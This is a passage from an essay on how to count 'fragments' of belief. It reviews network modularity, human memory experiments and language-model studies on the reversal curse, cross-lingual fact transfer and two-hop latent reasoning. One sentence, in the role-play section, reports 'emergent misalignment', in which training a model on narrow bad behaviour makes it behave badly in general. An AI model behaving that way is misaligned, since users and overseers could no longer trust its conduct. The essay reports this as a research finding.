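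Co-activation can still give a clear answer in some cases. Suppose that *frost* is active in weeks 1–7, *slugs* in weeks 1–8, *poles* in weeks 8–14 and *barrel* in weeks 9–14. The first two beliefs score 0.88 with each other, the last two score 0.86, and no other pair scores above 0.08. Both linkage rules then give the same two fragments at any threshold from 0.08 to 0.85. In the original example, the gardener's needs change gradually over the season, and there is no such gap between high and low scores.

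### Modularity

Modularity, a score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004 for finding groups in networks, doesn't require a threshold for each pair. It compares the links inside each group with the links one would expect there by chance. For each group, one calculates

w/W − γ(s/2W)²

and adds up the results. Here W is the total strength of all the links in the network, w is the strength of those inside the group, and s is the sum of its members' own totals, where a member's total is the strength of all its links. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance if each member kept its total. The number γ, called the resolution parameter, is 1 in the original version. Raising it increases the penalty for large groups.

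In the original garden example, let the strength of a link be the number of weeks in which both beliefs are active. The six links have strengths of 6, 6, 6, 4, 4 and 2, for a total of 28. If we group *frost* with *slugs* and *poles* with *barrel*, the links inside the groups have a combined strength of 12, or 0.43 of the total. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so the score is −0.07 when γ is 1. Keeping all four beliefs together scores 0, the highest possible score.

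This avoids the tie, since the division into three never has the highest modularity. But the best division depends on γ. It has one fragment when γ is below about 1.14, two when γ is between 1.14 and 1.75, and four when γ is higher. Nothing about the gardener determines which value to use. Standard modularity also puts each belief in only one group, so it can't include *parallel* in both of Lewis's fragments.

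Modularity can also fail to separate small groups, however distinct they are, if the network is large enough. Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy showed this in 2007, and it is known as the resolution limit. They illustrated this with a ring of tightly connected groups. Suppose someone's beliefs form such a ring, in groups of five, with a link between every two beliefs in a group and a single link from each group to the next. All the links are equally strong, and γ is 1.

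| Groups of five in the ring | Score with every group separate | Score with neighbors joined in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 30 | 0.876 | 0.888 |

It is better to keep the groups separate when there are 20 of them, but to join them in pairs when there are 30. So learning about ten new subjects could cause a person's old fragments to merge, even though the links within and between most of the old groups hadn't changed. This is a strange result if fragments are supposed to explain what the person can use together.

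Raising γ to any value from about 1.4 to 25 would separate the 30 groups again. But the groups in this example are all the same size. Andrea Lancichinetti and Fortunato showed in 2011 that when groups differ greatly in size, there may be no value of γ that keeps the small ones apart without also splitting the large ones. Fragments of belief could easily differ this much in size, since people probably know far more about their home town than about a city they once visited. The same difficulty would arise in grouping the features inside a neural network.

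Many divisions may also have nearly the same score. Benjamin Good, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Aaron Clauset found in 2010 that this is typical of modularity, and that the high-scoring divisions can differ considerably. In the ring of 30 groups, there are two equally good ways to pair every group with a neighbor. If some groups may also stay separate, there are 1,860,498 possible divisions, all of which score between 0.875 and 0.889 when γ is 1.

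None of these divisions breaks up a group of five. A fragmentationist could therefore count beliefs as sharing a fragment only if they stay together in every division with a score at or near the best. This rule would recover the 30 groups. It would help less with the gardener, whose four beliefs are all together at one resolution and all apart at another.

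## Storage and updating as a unit in human memory

On the fifth criterion, two beliefs share a fragment when the mind stores and revises them as a unit. If memory has divisions of its own, nobody needs to choose a threshold for how often two beliefs must be active together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that fragments are separate data structures in human memory. They contrast this with "the Web", a single store in which every belief is connected to every other and all of them guide thought and action at once.

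Their theory consists of five claims. People store information in separate fragments that they can access independently. When a belief and its negation are in the same fragment, this triggers a process that removes the conflict, but both can persist in separate fragments. People normally revise only one fragment at a time. Different fragments can hold their own copies of the same belief. The more copies a belief has, the harder it is to change.

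If people have such copies, Lewis could store one copy of his belief that the street and the railroad are parallel with each of his two maps. Each copy could then belong to exactly one fragment, even though the information in his fragments overlapped.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also use copies to explain why people cling to some beliefs. Most people who heard that mathematicians had devised an algebra in which 2 + 2 need not equal 4 would be curious. If they heard that ethicists had observed them closely and judged them to be very bad people, they would be upset and unlikely to agree. In a single web, a belief about arithmetic should be harder to give up, because more of the other beliefs would have to change with it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the belief that one is a good person may have a copy in every fragment. (People may also simply care more about being good than about algebra.)

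### A new fragment for each café

Each fragment has a heading, which is usually the person's concept of the place where they learned its contents. Someone who visits a café called Bar Bert for the first time starts a fragment with the heading Bar Bert, and everything they learn there goes into that fragment, even if it is unrelated to the café. If they learn the word "pusillanimous" there, a reminder of Bar Bert should help them recall the word's meaning.

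People search the headings of fragments before their contents. Suppose a regular at Bar Bert hears a great deal about it from a friend at another café, Cafe Cat. That information goes into the Cafe Cat fragment. A later mention of Bar Bert will open the Bar Bert fragment, which may contain less about the place. If no heading fits, people try a heading for something else they have noticed, favoring fragments they have used recently, and finally fall back on the largest fragment. They can also copy important information into a fragment with its own heading. If the regular learns at Bar Bert that warblers pass through New York in May, and wants to see some, they might start a fragment about warblers.

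Headings would explain why Jack can't name the person in 23-H. If he stores the fact that Beatrice Ogden lives there under the heading "Beatrice Ogden", he can retrieve it at once from her name but not from the apartment number, which matches no heading. This explanation needs only one fragment about Beatrice, whereas Jack's access table contains two bodies of information. Counting fragments by storage can therefore give a different number from counting them by access, even for the same person.

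It is less clear what counts as a new place. Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that a first visit to Spain opens separate fragments for Spain, Madrid Airport and the Sagrada Familia. They also suggest that, other things being equal, each new room gets a fragment. A tourist who walks through a museum with 30 rooms would then have 31 fragments, one for each room and one for the museum, or just one if the tourist thinks of the museum as a single place. The number depends on the tourist's concepts rather than a theorist's choice, but we would have to find out which concepts the tourist used without relying on what the tourist can recall together.

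### Changing beliefs together

Egan adds that fragments differ in which evidence changes them. In one example, someone is watching a movie during a thunderstorm when the power fails and the television goes dark. They go upstairs to check their email instead, flip the switch on the computer, and feel foolish when nothing happens. They know that the computer needs electricity, but they used the power failure to update only their beliefs about the television.

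If every piece of evidence changed every fragment, a person's fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to see how anyone became fragmented. Egan therefore wants a model of a fragmented mind to specify what each fragment contains, which behavior it guides and which evidence it responds to.

One could go further and define fragments by how beliefs respond to evidence. On a plausible version, two beliefs share a fragment if, whenever new information bears on both, the person brings both into line with it. Requiring that the same evidence always change both beliefs would be too strict, since learning that Nassau Street has a new name needn't change any belief about the tracks.

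This would reveal whether Ruth has one copy of the date of Founders' Day or two, which tests of access and joint use miss. Her answers will be the same either way until the town moves the holiday.

But beliefs can change together without being stored together. Ruth might hear the new date on the radio and correct both copies. Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention that two fragments might synchronize without merging and later diverge again. Conversely, the person in the thunderstorm might keep all their beliefs about electricity in one store and just not think of the computer. Their failure to update would then be an ordinary failure to use two beliefs together.

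Updating needs a limit too, because new information has endless consequences and nobody revises every belief it bears on. So updating can be better evidence of copies than present access is, but it doesn't define a fragment better unless facts about storage explain why some beliefs change together and others don't.

Experiments on memory might provide that explanation. In most of the relevant ones, people fail to revise or recall something they have learned. Separate memory stores could cause these failures, but so could a single store that people search with imperfect cues, stopping when they find an adequate answer.

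### A warehouse fire

People often keep using information after they learn that it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, one per page. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One of these groups read in the next message that the closet had been empty, and the other read this correction in the twelfth message. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty. After a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions about the fire.

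| Average per student | Immediate correction | Late correction | Never read about paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to paint or gas as if they had been there | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Answers that fit careless storage | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

All the students who read the late correction remembered it, and 91 percent of those who read the immediate correction did too. Leaving out the students who had forgotten the correction didn't change the pattern. The timing of the correction made no significant difference.

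Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that students like these had contradictory beliefs in different fragments. On their account, questions about causes activated the fragment that contained the paint and gas, while a question about corrections activated the other. But some questions were only about what was possible, such as what "could have caused the explosions". A student who suspected the correction was mistaken could mention gas cylinders without contradicting themselves.

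The immediate correction is also awkward for Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory. The students read both messages in the same room, on consecutive pages, so one would expect the messages to enter the same fragment and their conflict to trigger a revision. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the correction may have gone into a new fragment because it offered no other cause of the fire, or merely because time had passed, but if the time it takes to turn a page is enough, reading a 13-page booklet could create 13 fragments.

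Johnson and Seifert offer two explanations that require only one store. One is that readers look for causes that make a story coherent, and the paint and gas fill a gap that the correction leaves open. The other is that merely mentioning the paint and gas may make them easier to recall. A result from Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, fits the second explanation. In two of their experiments, the control group never read the false report, but read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had read the false report.

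In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the study with 44 French speakers and a control group that read only that the closet was empty. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four answers by plausibility. Those who had read the false report gave an average of 21.7 of the 60 points to answers connected with it, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 times the typical spread within a group, compared with 1.52 times in an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. The effect seems to be real but smaller than it first appeared, and it may not extend to every topic. *Did he or didn't he* reports mixed evidence for the effect in three experiments on people's impressions of a man called John.

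Laurent and colleagues' results don't require contradictory beliefs either. The false report raised the share of points for the related answers from 26 to 36 percent. A person with a single, consistent set of beliefs could be that much more confident that something in the closet had caused the fire.

Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, came closer to testing whether people start a new fragment when they move to a new place. In their first experiment, students read a false claim, such as that bad weather had caused an emergency landing, and later read a retraction. Half of them moved to a differently furnished room before reading the retraction, and everyone answered questions in a third room. On a 0 to 10 scale of reliance on the false claim, those who had moved scored 3.57 and those who had stayed scored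 4.00. A separate online group that read no retraction scored 6.50. In a second experiment, 100 people investigated a burglary in virtual reality. Those who moved from the crime scene to a police station before reading the retraction scored 3.43, compared with 4.24 for those who stayed.

In the first experiment, the people who moved relied on the claim no more than the people who stayed, and in the second they relied on it less. If the move had put the claim and the retraction in separate fragments, we would expect them to rely on it more. A defender could reply that when the questions came in the third room, the most recently used fragment was the one with the retraction. That would explain why moving helped, but not why the people who stayed, who should have had both pieces of information in one fragment, still used the false claim at all.

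### Two guesses from one person

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked without warning for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the delay increased the benefit. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and that a second guess after three weeks was worth about a third as much. In a preregistered replication in 2014, Sara Steegen and colleagues also found that averaging helped, both immediately and after three weeks.

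Second guesses were usually worse than first guesses, so people hadn't simply found better information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that each guess drew on a different fragment, with its own sources of error. They argue that if people used everything they knew each time, a second guess would only add noise. But averaging the two guesses would still reduce noise. If each guess is a person's best estimate plus an independent random error, and the errors are typically the same size, the average has half the error variance of a single guess.

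A single store also explains why waiting between guesses helps. Suppose someone half-remembers twelve facts about airports, each suggesting a different percentage, and bases each guess on whichever four come to mind. The same facts are likely to come to mind again a minute later, so the two guesses will share most of their errors. After three weeks, the person may think of a different four.

Someone who knows twelve relevant facts could base a guess on any of 495 combinations of four, but it would be odd to conclude that they have 495 fragments. Kathleen Hourihan and Aaron Benjamin found in 2010 that people with a shorter memory span gained more from averaging their own guesses, as one would expect if the benefit comes from considering only a few facts at a time. This doesn't rule out fragments, but the guesses can be explained without dividing memory into separate stores.

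### Objects in a basket and on a table

*Reconsolidation of episodic memories* (Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues, 2007) provides the most direct evidence that people update a stored unit. In the first of three sessions, participants learned 20 everyday objects, such as a tennis ball and a stapler, which the experimenter placed in a blue basket. In the second session, one group returned to the same room and answered a question about the first session, while the other group went to a different room with a different experimenter and got no reminder. Both groups then learned another 20 objects, which lay on a table. In the third session, participants tried to recall the objects.

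The reminded group often included objects from the second set when recalling the first, but rarely included objects from the first when recalling the second. The group without a reminder made few mistakes of either kind. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, the reminder reopened the fragment from the first session, and some of the new objects went into it. On their account, the other group stored the second set in a new fragment because they were in a new room.

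*The dynamics of memory* (Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues, 2008) found that the room was the crucial part of the reminder. People added new objects to the old set only if they had learned the new objects in the original room. This fits the idea that people file information by place, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes went in only one direction. If the reminded group had put both sets into one fragment, they should also have included objects from the first set when recalling the second. They must have distinguished the second set in another way, such as by a label on each object or a second fragment for the second session. But a label could keep the two sets apart in a single store, and the theory doesn't explain why a second fragment would open in a familiar room.

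*Human memory reconsolidation can be explained using the temporal context model* offers an explanation with a single memory store. In this model, people link each object to a mental context, which includes their surroundings and whatever else they have recently had in mind. A reminder brings back the context of the first session while people learn the second set, so they link the new objects to both contexts. They never link the old objects to the context of the second session. The following link strengths, chosen only for illustration, show how this could produce mistakes in one direction.

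| Context that the person brings to mind | Link to first set | Link to second set |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Second session | 0 | 1.0 |

Thinking back to the first session brings to mind the first set and some of the second, while thinking back to the second session brings to mind only the second set. If an object counts as available when its link to the context is at least 0.3, the second set is available in both contexts. With a threshold of 0.5, each set is available in only one context. The data don't determine which threshold to use.

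Other explanations don't divide memory into stores. *Modeling Reconsolidation in Kernel Associative Memory* simulates the experiment in a model that retrieves images by association. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* considers whether the reminder makes the two sessions harder to tell apart in time, and argues that researchers have overextended the idea that recalling a memory makes it open to change.

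The effect depends on more than place. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, varied people's moods and found evidence of updating only when the mood was the same in every session, including the final test. If people had simply added the new objects to an old store in the second session, it's unclear why a different mood at the test would keep those objects out of their answers. In *When Forgetting Preserves Memory*, telling people to forget the first set before they learned the second could prevent the mixing, even in the original room. In experiments with five-year-olds, the place triggered updating only if it was unfamiliar. In the children's own homes, other reminders, such as the experimenter, became more effective.

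Adding moods, instructions and familiarity to the headings of fragments would let smaller and smaller differences open a new fragment, until the headings included almost everything that can serve as a cue.

### Returning to the same room

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also appeal to the more general finding that people remember things better in the place where they learned them. In a 1975 experiment, Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley had 16 divers learn lists of 36 words either on shore or underwater.

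| Where the divers learned the words | Average recalled on shore | Average recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| On shore | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

Even in this experiment, the divers recalled about two-thirds as many words in the other place as in the original one. They found what they had learned harder to retrieve, but had not lost access to it. Jaap Murre repeated the experiment and reported in 2021 that he could not reproduce the original pattern. Steven Smith and Edward Vela's 2001 review found that place does affect memory, but with an average effect of only 0.28 standard deviations. On the usual assumptions, someone tested in the original place would recall more than someone tested elsewhere about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if place made no difference.

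The doorway effect looks more like a boundary between fragments. Gabriel Radvansky and colleagues found that people carrying objects through a series of rooms were slower and less accurate at recognizing an object after moving to a new room. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this as evidence that new rooms open new fragments. But as Sanderson and colleagues note, returning to the original room didn't restore people's memory. If people had stored information about the object under that room, going back should have helped.

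Attempts to replicate the doorway effect have had mixed results. In 2021, Jessica McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of doorways on forgetting in four experiments with virtual rooms, videos and real movement. When people also had a demanding second task, they made more false identifications after passing through a doorway, so the effect may appear mainly under heavy mental load.

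Conditioning provides stronger evidence that a change of place can bring old information back. Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and then hears the bell in another room, without food, until it stops salivating. When it returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. Researchers find this effect, called renewal, in humans too, and even after as many as 160 trials without food. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that what the dog learns in the second room leaves the copy of the association from the first room unchanged. Similarly, they think an intervention may reduce someone's implicit bias only briefly because it may change one copy of an association and leave others as they were.

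Renewal counts against the idea that new learning simply erases the old. But the dog could keep two entries in one store, one connecting the bell with food in the first room and the other connecting it with no food in the second. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves describe the association as a relation between the bell, the food and a context. A single store could hold every such relation the dog had learned.

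### Wildfires and back burns

Work on what Stephan Lewandowsky calls knowledge partitioning comes closest to showing the kind of boundary Lewis needed. In 2000, Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced Australian bushfire commanders to predict how simulated fires would spread. Fires tend to move with the wind and uphill. When the wind blew downhill, the commanders' predictions depended on how the fire was labeled. If the problem described a wildfire to control, they usually predicted that it would spread with the wind. If it described an identical fire as a back burn, which firefighters light on purpose to remove fuel from a wildfire's path, they predicted that it would spread uphill, against the wind.

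Like Lewis, the commanders gave confident but incompatible answers to the same question. They might have learned one rule from wildfires in strong winds and another from back burns in light winds, where slope matters more. The label "wildfire" or "back burn" then led them to apply the corresponding rule, even when the wind and slope were the same.

In 2004, Lee-Xieng Yang and Lewandowsky had people sort items into categories. A context cue indicated which part of the full rule would be useful, but it didn't predict an item's category. Many participants learned a different partial strategy for each context, and knowledge they demonstrably used in one context didn't affect how they sorted items in the other.

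Yang and Lewandowsky then compared two computer models. One compared each new item with stored examples, giving more or less weight to features such as the context, and couldn't reproduce the results. The other could also learn which way of classifying to use for which examples, and it did reproduce them. This is evidence against at least one kind of single store with graded cues, which the other experiments here don't provide. But the successful model also stores examples and adds a mechanism for choosing among ways of using them, so the boundary may lie in how people select a rule rather than in where they store information. Many participants, but not all, divided the task in this way, so people may differ in how fragmented they are about the same material.

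### Divided storage or limited search

Bendaña and Mandelbaum recognize this general problem. In a footnote, they ask how to tell whether limited access to information comes from a bad search procedure or poor organization, and say they have "absolutely no idea of how to go about addressing it". They identify databases partly by the patterns of access the databases allow, so they see no important difference between having two databases but being able to use only one at a time, and having one database but being able to reach only half of it.

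That is reasonable if the aim is to refute the Web, since neither arrangement gives people all their information at once. But it makes fragments hard to count. Suppose Lewis has twelve beliefs about Princeton and can recall six on Nassau Street and the other six on the train. If patterns of access determine how many stores he has, he has two. But then the storage criterion is no longer an alternative to the access criterion, and we again need to decide how finely to divide the conditions. If the number of stores is a further fact about him, he might have one or two, and what he recalls in those places doesn't tell us which.

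Testing other cues might help show whether Lewis's beliefs are really divided. If he has two stores of six beliefs and can use only one at a time, a photograph of the station, a question about the library and a walk in the rain should each bring back one of the same two sets. If he has one store of all twelve and each cue brings back the six beliefs most closely linked to it, there are 924 possible sets. Finding the same two sets under many different cues would therefore support a real division. If Norby is right that different memories have different cues, we might instead find many overlapping sets.

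Another test would be to turn one virtual room gradually into another and see whether people's recall changes suddenly or gradually. Each person's recall would have to be analyzed separately, because if people switched suddenly but at different points, the average would still change gradually. A sudden change wouldn't prove that there were two stores, because a search of a single store that followed only the strongest cue would also switch suddenly.

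Evidence of copies wouldn't show that they are in separate stores either. A notebook can have the same phone number on two pages, and its owner may correct only one of them. In the same way, Ruth could have two records of the date of Founders' Day in one store.

One way to avoid the problem is to drop the claim about storage. *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (Bendaña 2024) gives a minimal definition on which a mind is fragmented if its access to information is selective and depends on some variable, instead of being global and constant. Almost all of the experiments fit this definition. But it leaves open what the variable is and how many values it has, so it doesn't determine how many fragments a mind has.

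Bendaña and Mandelbaum suspect that the truth is somewhere between the Web and their own theory. Memory might, for example, consist of clusters of beliefs with many links inside each cluster and fewer between them. Even if we knew everything about how a person's memory worked, we would need a threshold to count the stores, unless there was a clear gap between strong and weak links. Grouping beliefs by co-activation also requires a threshold.

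## The criteria applied to language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions. The weights usually stay fixed after training. A user supplies a prompt, and the model continues the text one token at a time.

Researchers can study language models in ways they can't study people. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, remove a fact from its training data, and record or alter its internal activity. But before asking how a model's information divides into fragments, we have to decide what has the information.

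### Weights, conversations and personas

Suppose one user tells a model that a meeting has moved to Friday, while another user asks the same model about the meeting in a separate conversation. The news affects only the first conversation. If the model is the believer, it has information available in one situation but not in another, which looks like fragmentation. If each conversation is a separate believer, neither has to be fragmented.

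In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have "quasi-beliefs". He takes a quasi-agent to be a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. *The Artificial Self* is more permissive and holds that the boundary can coherently be drawn in many places, including around a running instance, a model or a persona.

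A persona is a character that a model plays, such as the helpful assistant that companies train it to be. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word for characters with a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, and excludes the many others as too fleeting and shallow. If the model is the believer, its personas might be fragments. For example, a model playing Aristotle denies that the Earth orbits the Sun, then affirms it again when the role-play ends.

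*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used behavioral tests and truth probes to test whether role-play changes more than a model's output. Truth probes are simple classifiers that predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true. Prompting a model to play a character changed its answers but hardly changed its internal representation of what was true. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, had much the same effect when the examples only showed the character's answers. A method designed to train a character into the weights shifted the internal representation modestly, most clearly in the larger model. The largest shift came from "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

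A model prompted to play Aristotle therefore resembles the person who merely goes along with talk of a man's gold tooth. Characters produced by more extensive training are better candidates for fragments.

Most of the studies below test facts that training has stored in the weights, so we can reasonably apply the criteria to the weights. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a simple argument that these facts are beliefs, since models know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. It also discusses the worry that a model's internal states might represent the world without being beliefs, because a false belief is defective and not every false representation is. We can ask which pieces of information belong to the same fragment without settling whether they are beliefs.

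### Facts that work in only one direction

Jack can recall Beatrice Ogden's apartment from her name, but not her name from the apartment. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that language models can have the same problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", giving each fact in 30 wordings. The model produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time when the prompt contained the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when the prompt contained the name.

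They also trained it on facts in which the name came first. It was right 50 percent of the time in the trained direction and never in the reverse direction, where it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the difficulty was specific to information in the weights.

Berglund and colleagues found a weaker version when they asked about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 percent of celebrities, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33 percent of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success.

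Later work has found training methods that avoid the problem, but standard training still produces it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on most facts in both directions but left out the reverse of the facts they would test. Models trained only to predict the next token, including one with 4 billion parameters, scored close to zero on the reverse questions. They did much better after training with masks, which hide part of a sentence for the model to fill in.

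| Type of fact | Masked language model | Next-token model with masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

All of these scores fell to zero when training never hid the item that the reverse question asks for.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then found that the models' internal activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. A simple classifier also had trouble telling whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact, although which other facts it mixed up with the reverse depended on the kind of training. They conclude that the models probably stored two entries, one for each direction, though they haven't ruled out a more complicated connection between the two.

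This is the kind of evidence about copies that is missing for Ruth and the date of Founders' Day. It also separates two criteria that are hard to separate in people. After masked training, the fact is available in both directions, so the access criterion no longer gives a reason to divide it. If there are two entries, the storage criterion might still put them in different fragments, but, as with Ruth, both could be in one store.

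In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data but kept next-token training. A model with a billion parameters then answered half of the reverse questions, up from almost none. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that such tests need to reverse the relation correctly. "Alice is a nurse" doesn't imply that a nurse is Alice, so a model that fails to complete "A nurse is" with "Alice" hasn't lost access to anything.

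The 2026 experiments used small models, and the strongest current ones may well do better. In models that small, though, direction is a very clear access condition.

### The same fact in English and Persian

Language is a less clear case. If a model answers a question in English but not in Persian, it may be unable to retrieve the fact from a Persian prompt, or it may not have learned the Persian words it needs. If it answers in both languages, it may have read the fact separately in each.

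In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a small English model (572 million parameters) on about 55 billion tokens of Persian text, from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 facts. They then had the model choose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

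| Persian training text | Right in Persian when right in English | Right in Persian when wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| All mentions of the subjects deleted | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Complete | 59.7% | 32.1% |

Deleting a similar amount of other text made almost no difference, so the drop from the bottom row to the middle one is due to the missing facts. The rise from the top row to the middle one suggests that some facts crossed over from English. If the model was right 27.5 percent of the time on facts that hadn't crossed over, a score of 39.9 percent means that only about 17 percent of the facts had.

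That figure depends on the wrong answers in the test. With randomly chosen wrong answers, the corresponding scores were 33.7 and 49.9 percent, and the same calculation gives about 24 percent. The model's accuracy in Persian also depended on how often the English training text mentioned a subject. With fewer than 1,000 mentions, the model did little better than guessing. With between 100,000 and 10 million, it was right 46 to 51 percent of the time. Facts are therefore available in Persian to different degrees, so we can't simply divide them into two fragments, one for each language. We would have to choose how available a fact must be to count.

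Larger models transfer more facts between languages. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tested facts in the language in which a model was likely to have learned them and then in other languages. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, was right in both languages 41.3 percent of the time. When the commercial models were right in the original language, each was also right in the other more than 60 percent of the time. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are a minimum for what is possible now. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) proposes prompts that trigger recall of facts tied to a particular language. If such prompts work, the facts a model can recall depend on added instructions as well as the language of the question.

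### Two facts and one answer

A language model can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Comparing the two is a convenient way to test the joint-use criterion, because a model may easily combine two facts when it writes out its reasoning but be unable to combine them otherwise.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught invented facts to four models, including GPT-4o. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The facts came in 693 such pairs. For 450 of them, training also included questions that needed both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to answer this type of question. The test used the other 243 pairs.

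The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could generally combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance, except in some cases. A model could combine some facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also succeeded about 20 percent of the time when it had learned one fact in fine-tuning and the other in its original training. For example, it might learn in fine-tuning that an invented person's favorite programming language is Scala, and already know who created Scala. Since the model knew only about 65 percent of the older facts, it combined roughly a third of the pairs in which it knew both facts.

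The result for shared documents is reminiscent of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's proposal that people file information by where they learned it. But the model might not have combined anything in that case. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, training may link them directly, without going through Hay.

They also suggest why the model doesn't combine facts from separate documents. When it learns who Russ married, it represents Hay in a way that suits producing the word "Hay". To look up where Hay was born, it may need to represent Hay the way it does when the name is in the prompt.

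Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this mismatch in a small network with eight layers, or stages of processing. The network learned every individual fact, but its two-step training questions used only some of them. In later tests, it could combine two facts only if the one needed for the second step had appeared in those questions, whether or not the first had. It could recall both facts separately even when it failed to combine them.

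Zhang and colleagues observed the network finding the intermediate item in its lower layers. They then replaced its representation of that item with one taken from a different fact about the same item. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network still answered correctly after the replacement, and at about the same time it got better at answering new two-step questions. A shared format, meaning a consistent way of representing an item, seems to help explain joint use here. It isn't enough by itself, because the upper layers had learned to output some facts but not to use them for a second step.

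Looping, a design in which the network passes its results through the same layers twice, solved the problem in this setting, but it doesn't always. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used two-step questions whose intermediate item had not appeared in any two-step training example. Standard networks and existing looped ones answered almost none of them. Two of the three versions of a new looped design answered nearly all of them, but only when training scored the final answer alone. When training scored every token, as it does for real language models, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the network could still recall both facts. By the joint-use criterion, the two facts would have been part of the same fragment for a time and then stopped being so, although neither fact had changed.

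Large models have improved quickly at combining facts from their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and didn't let them write out any reasoning.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
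| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four steps. Rohan Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can manage four or five steps even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani thinks looping may be part of the reason. So current models no longer fail at two-step questions in general, but they still fail at longer ones.

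Greenblatt also found that adding meaningless text helped. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46 to 60 percent with two steps and from 18 to 34 percent with three. The numbers contain no hint about the answer, but they let the network do more computation before it responds. This suggests that a limit on processing, as with the bad chess player who needs more time, causes many of these failures, and not fragmentation. To attribute them to fragmentation, we would have to say, implausibly, that the added numbers merge some of the model's fragments.

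Other failures depend on what the facts are about. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose answer a model might have linked directly to the starting point. The best models combined 80 percent of pairs of facts when the intermediate item was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two steps, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. It looks more like a division in the information itself, although years may be harder to represent in a form that a second step can use.

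### What else changes when a fact changes

Researchers can apply the updating criterion to a model by changing one fact and checking which others change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which changing the president of the United States should also change the first lady, but not the capital or the currency.

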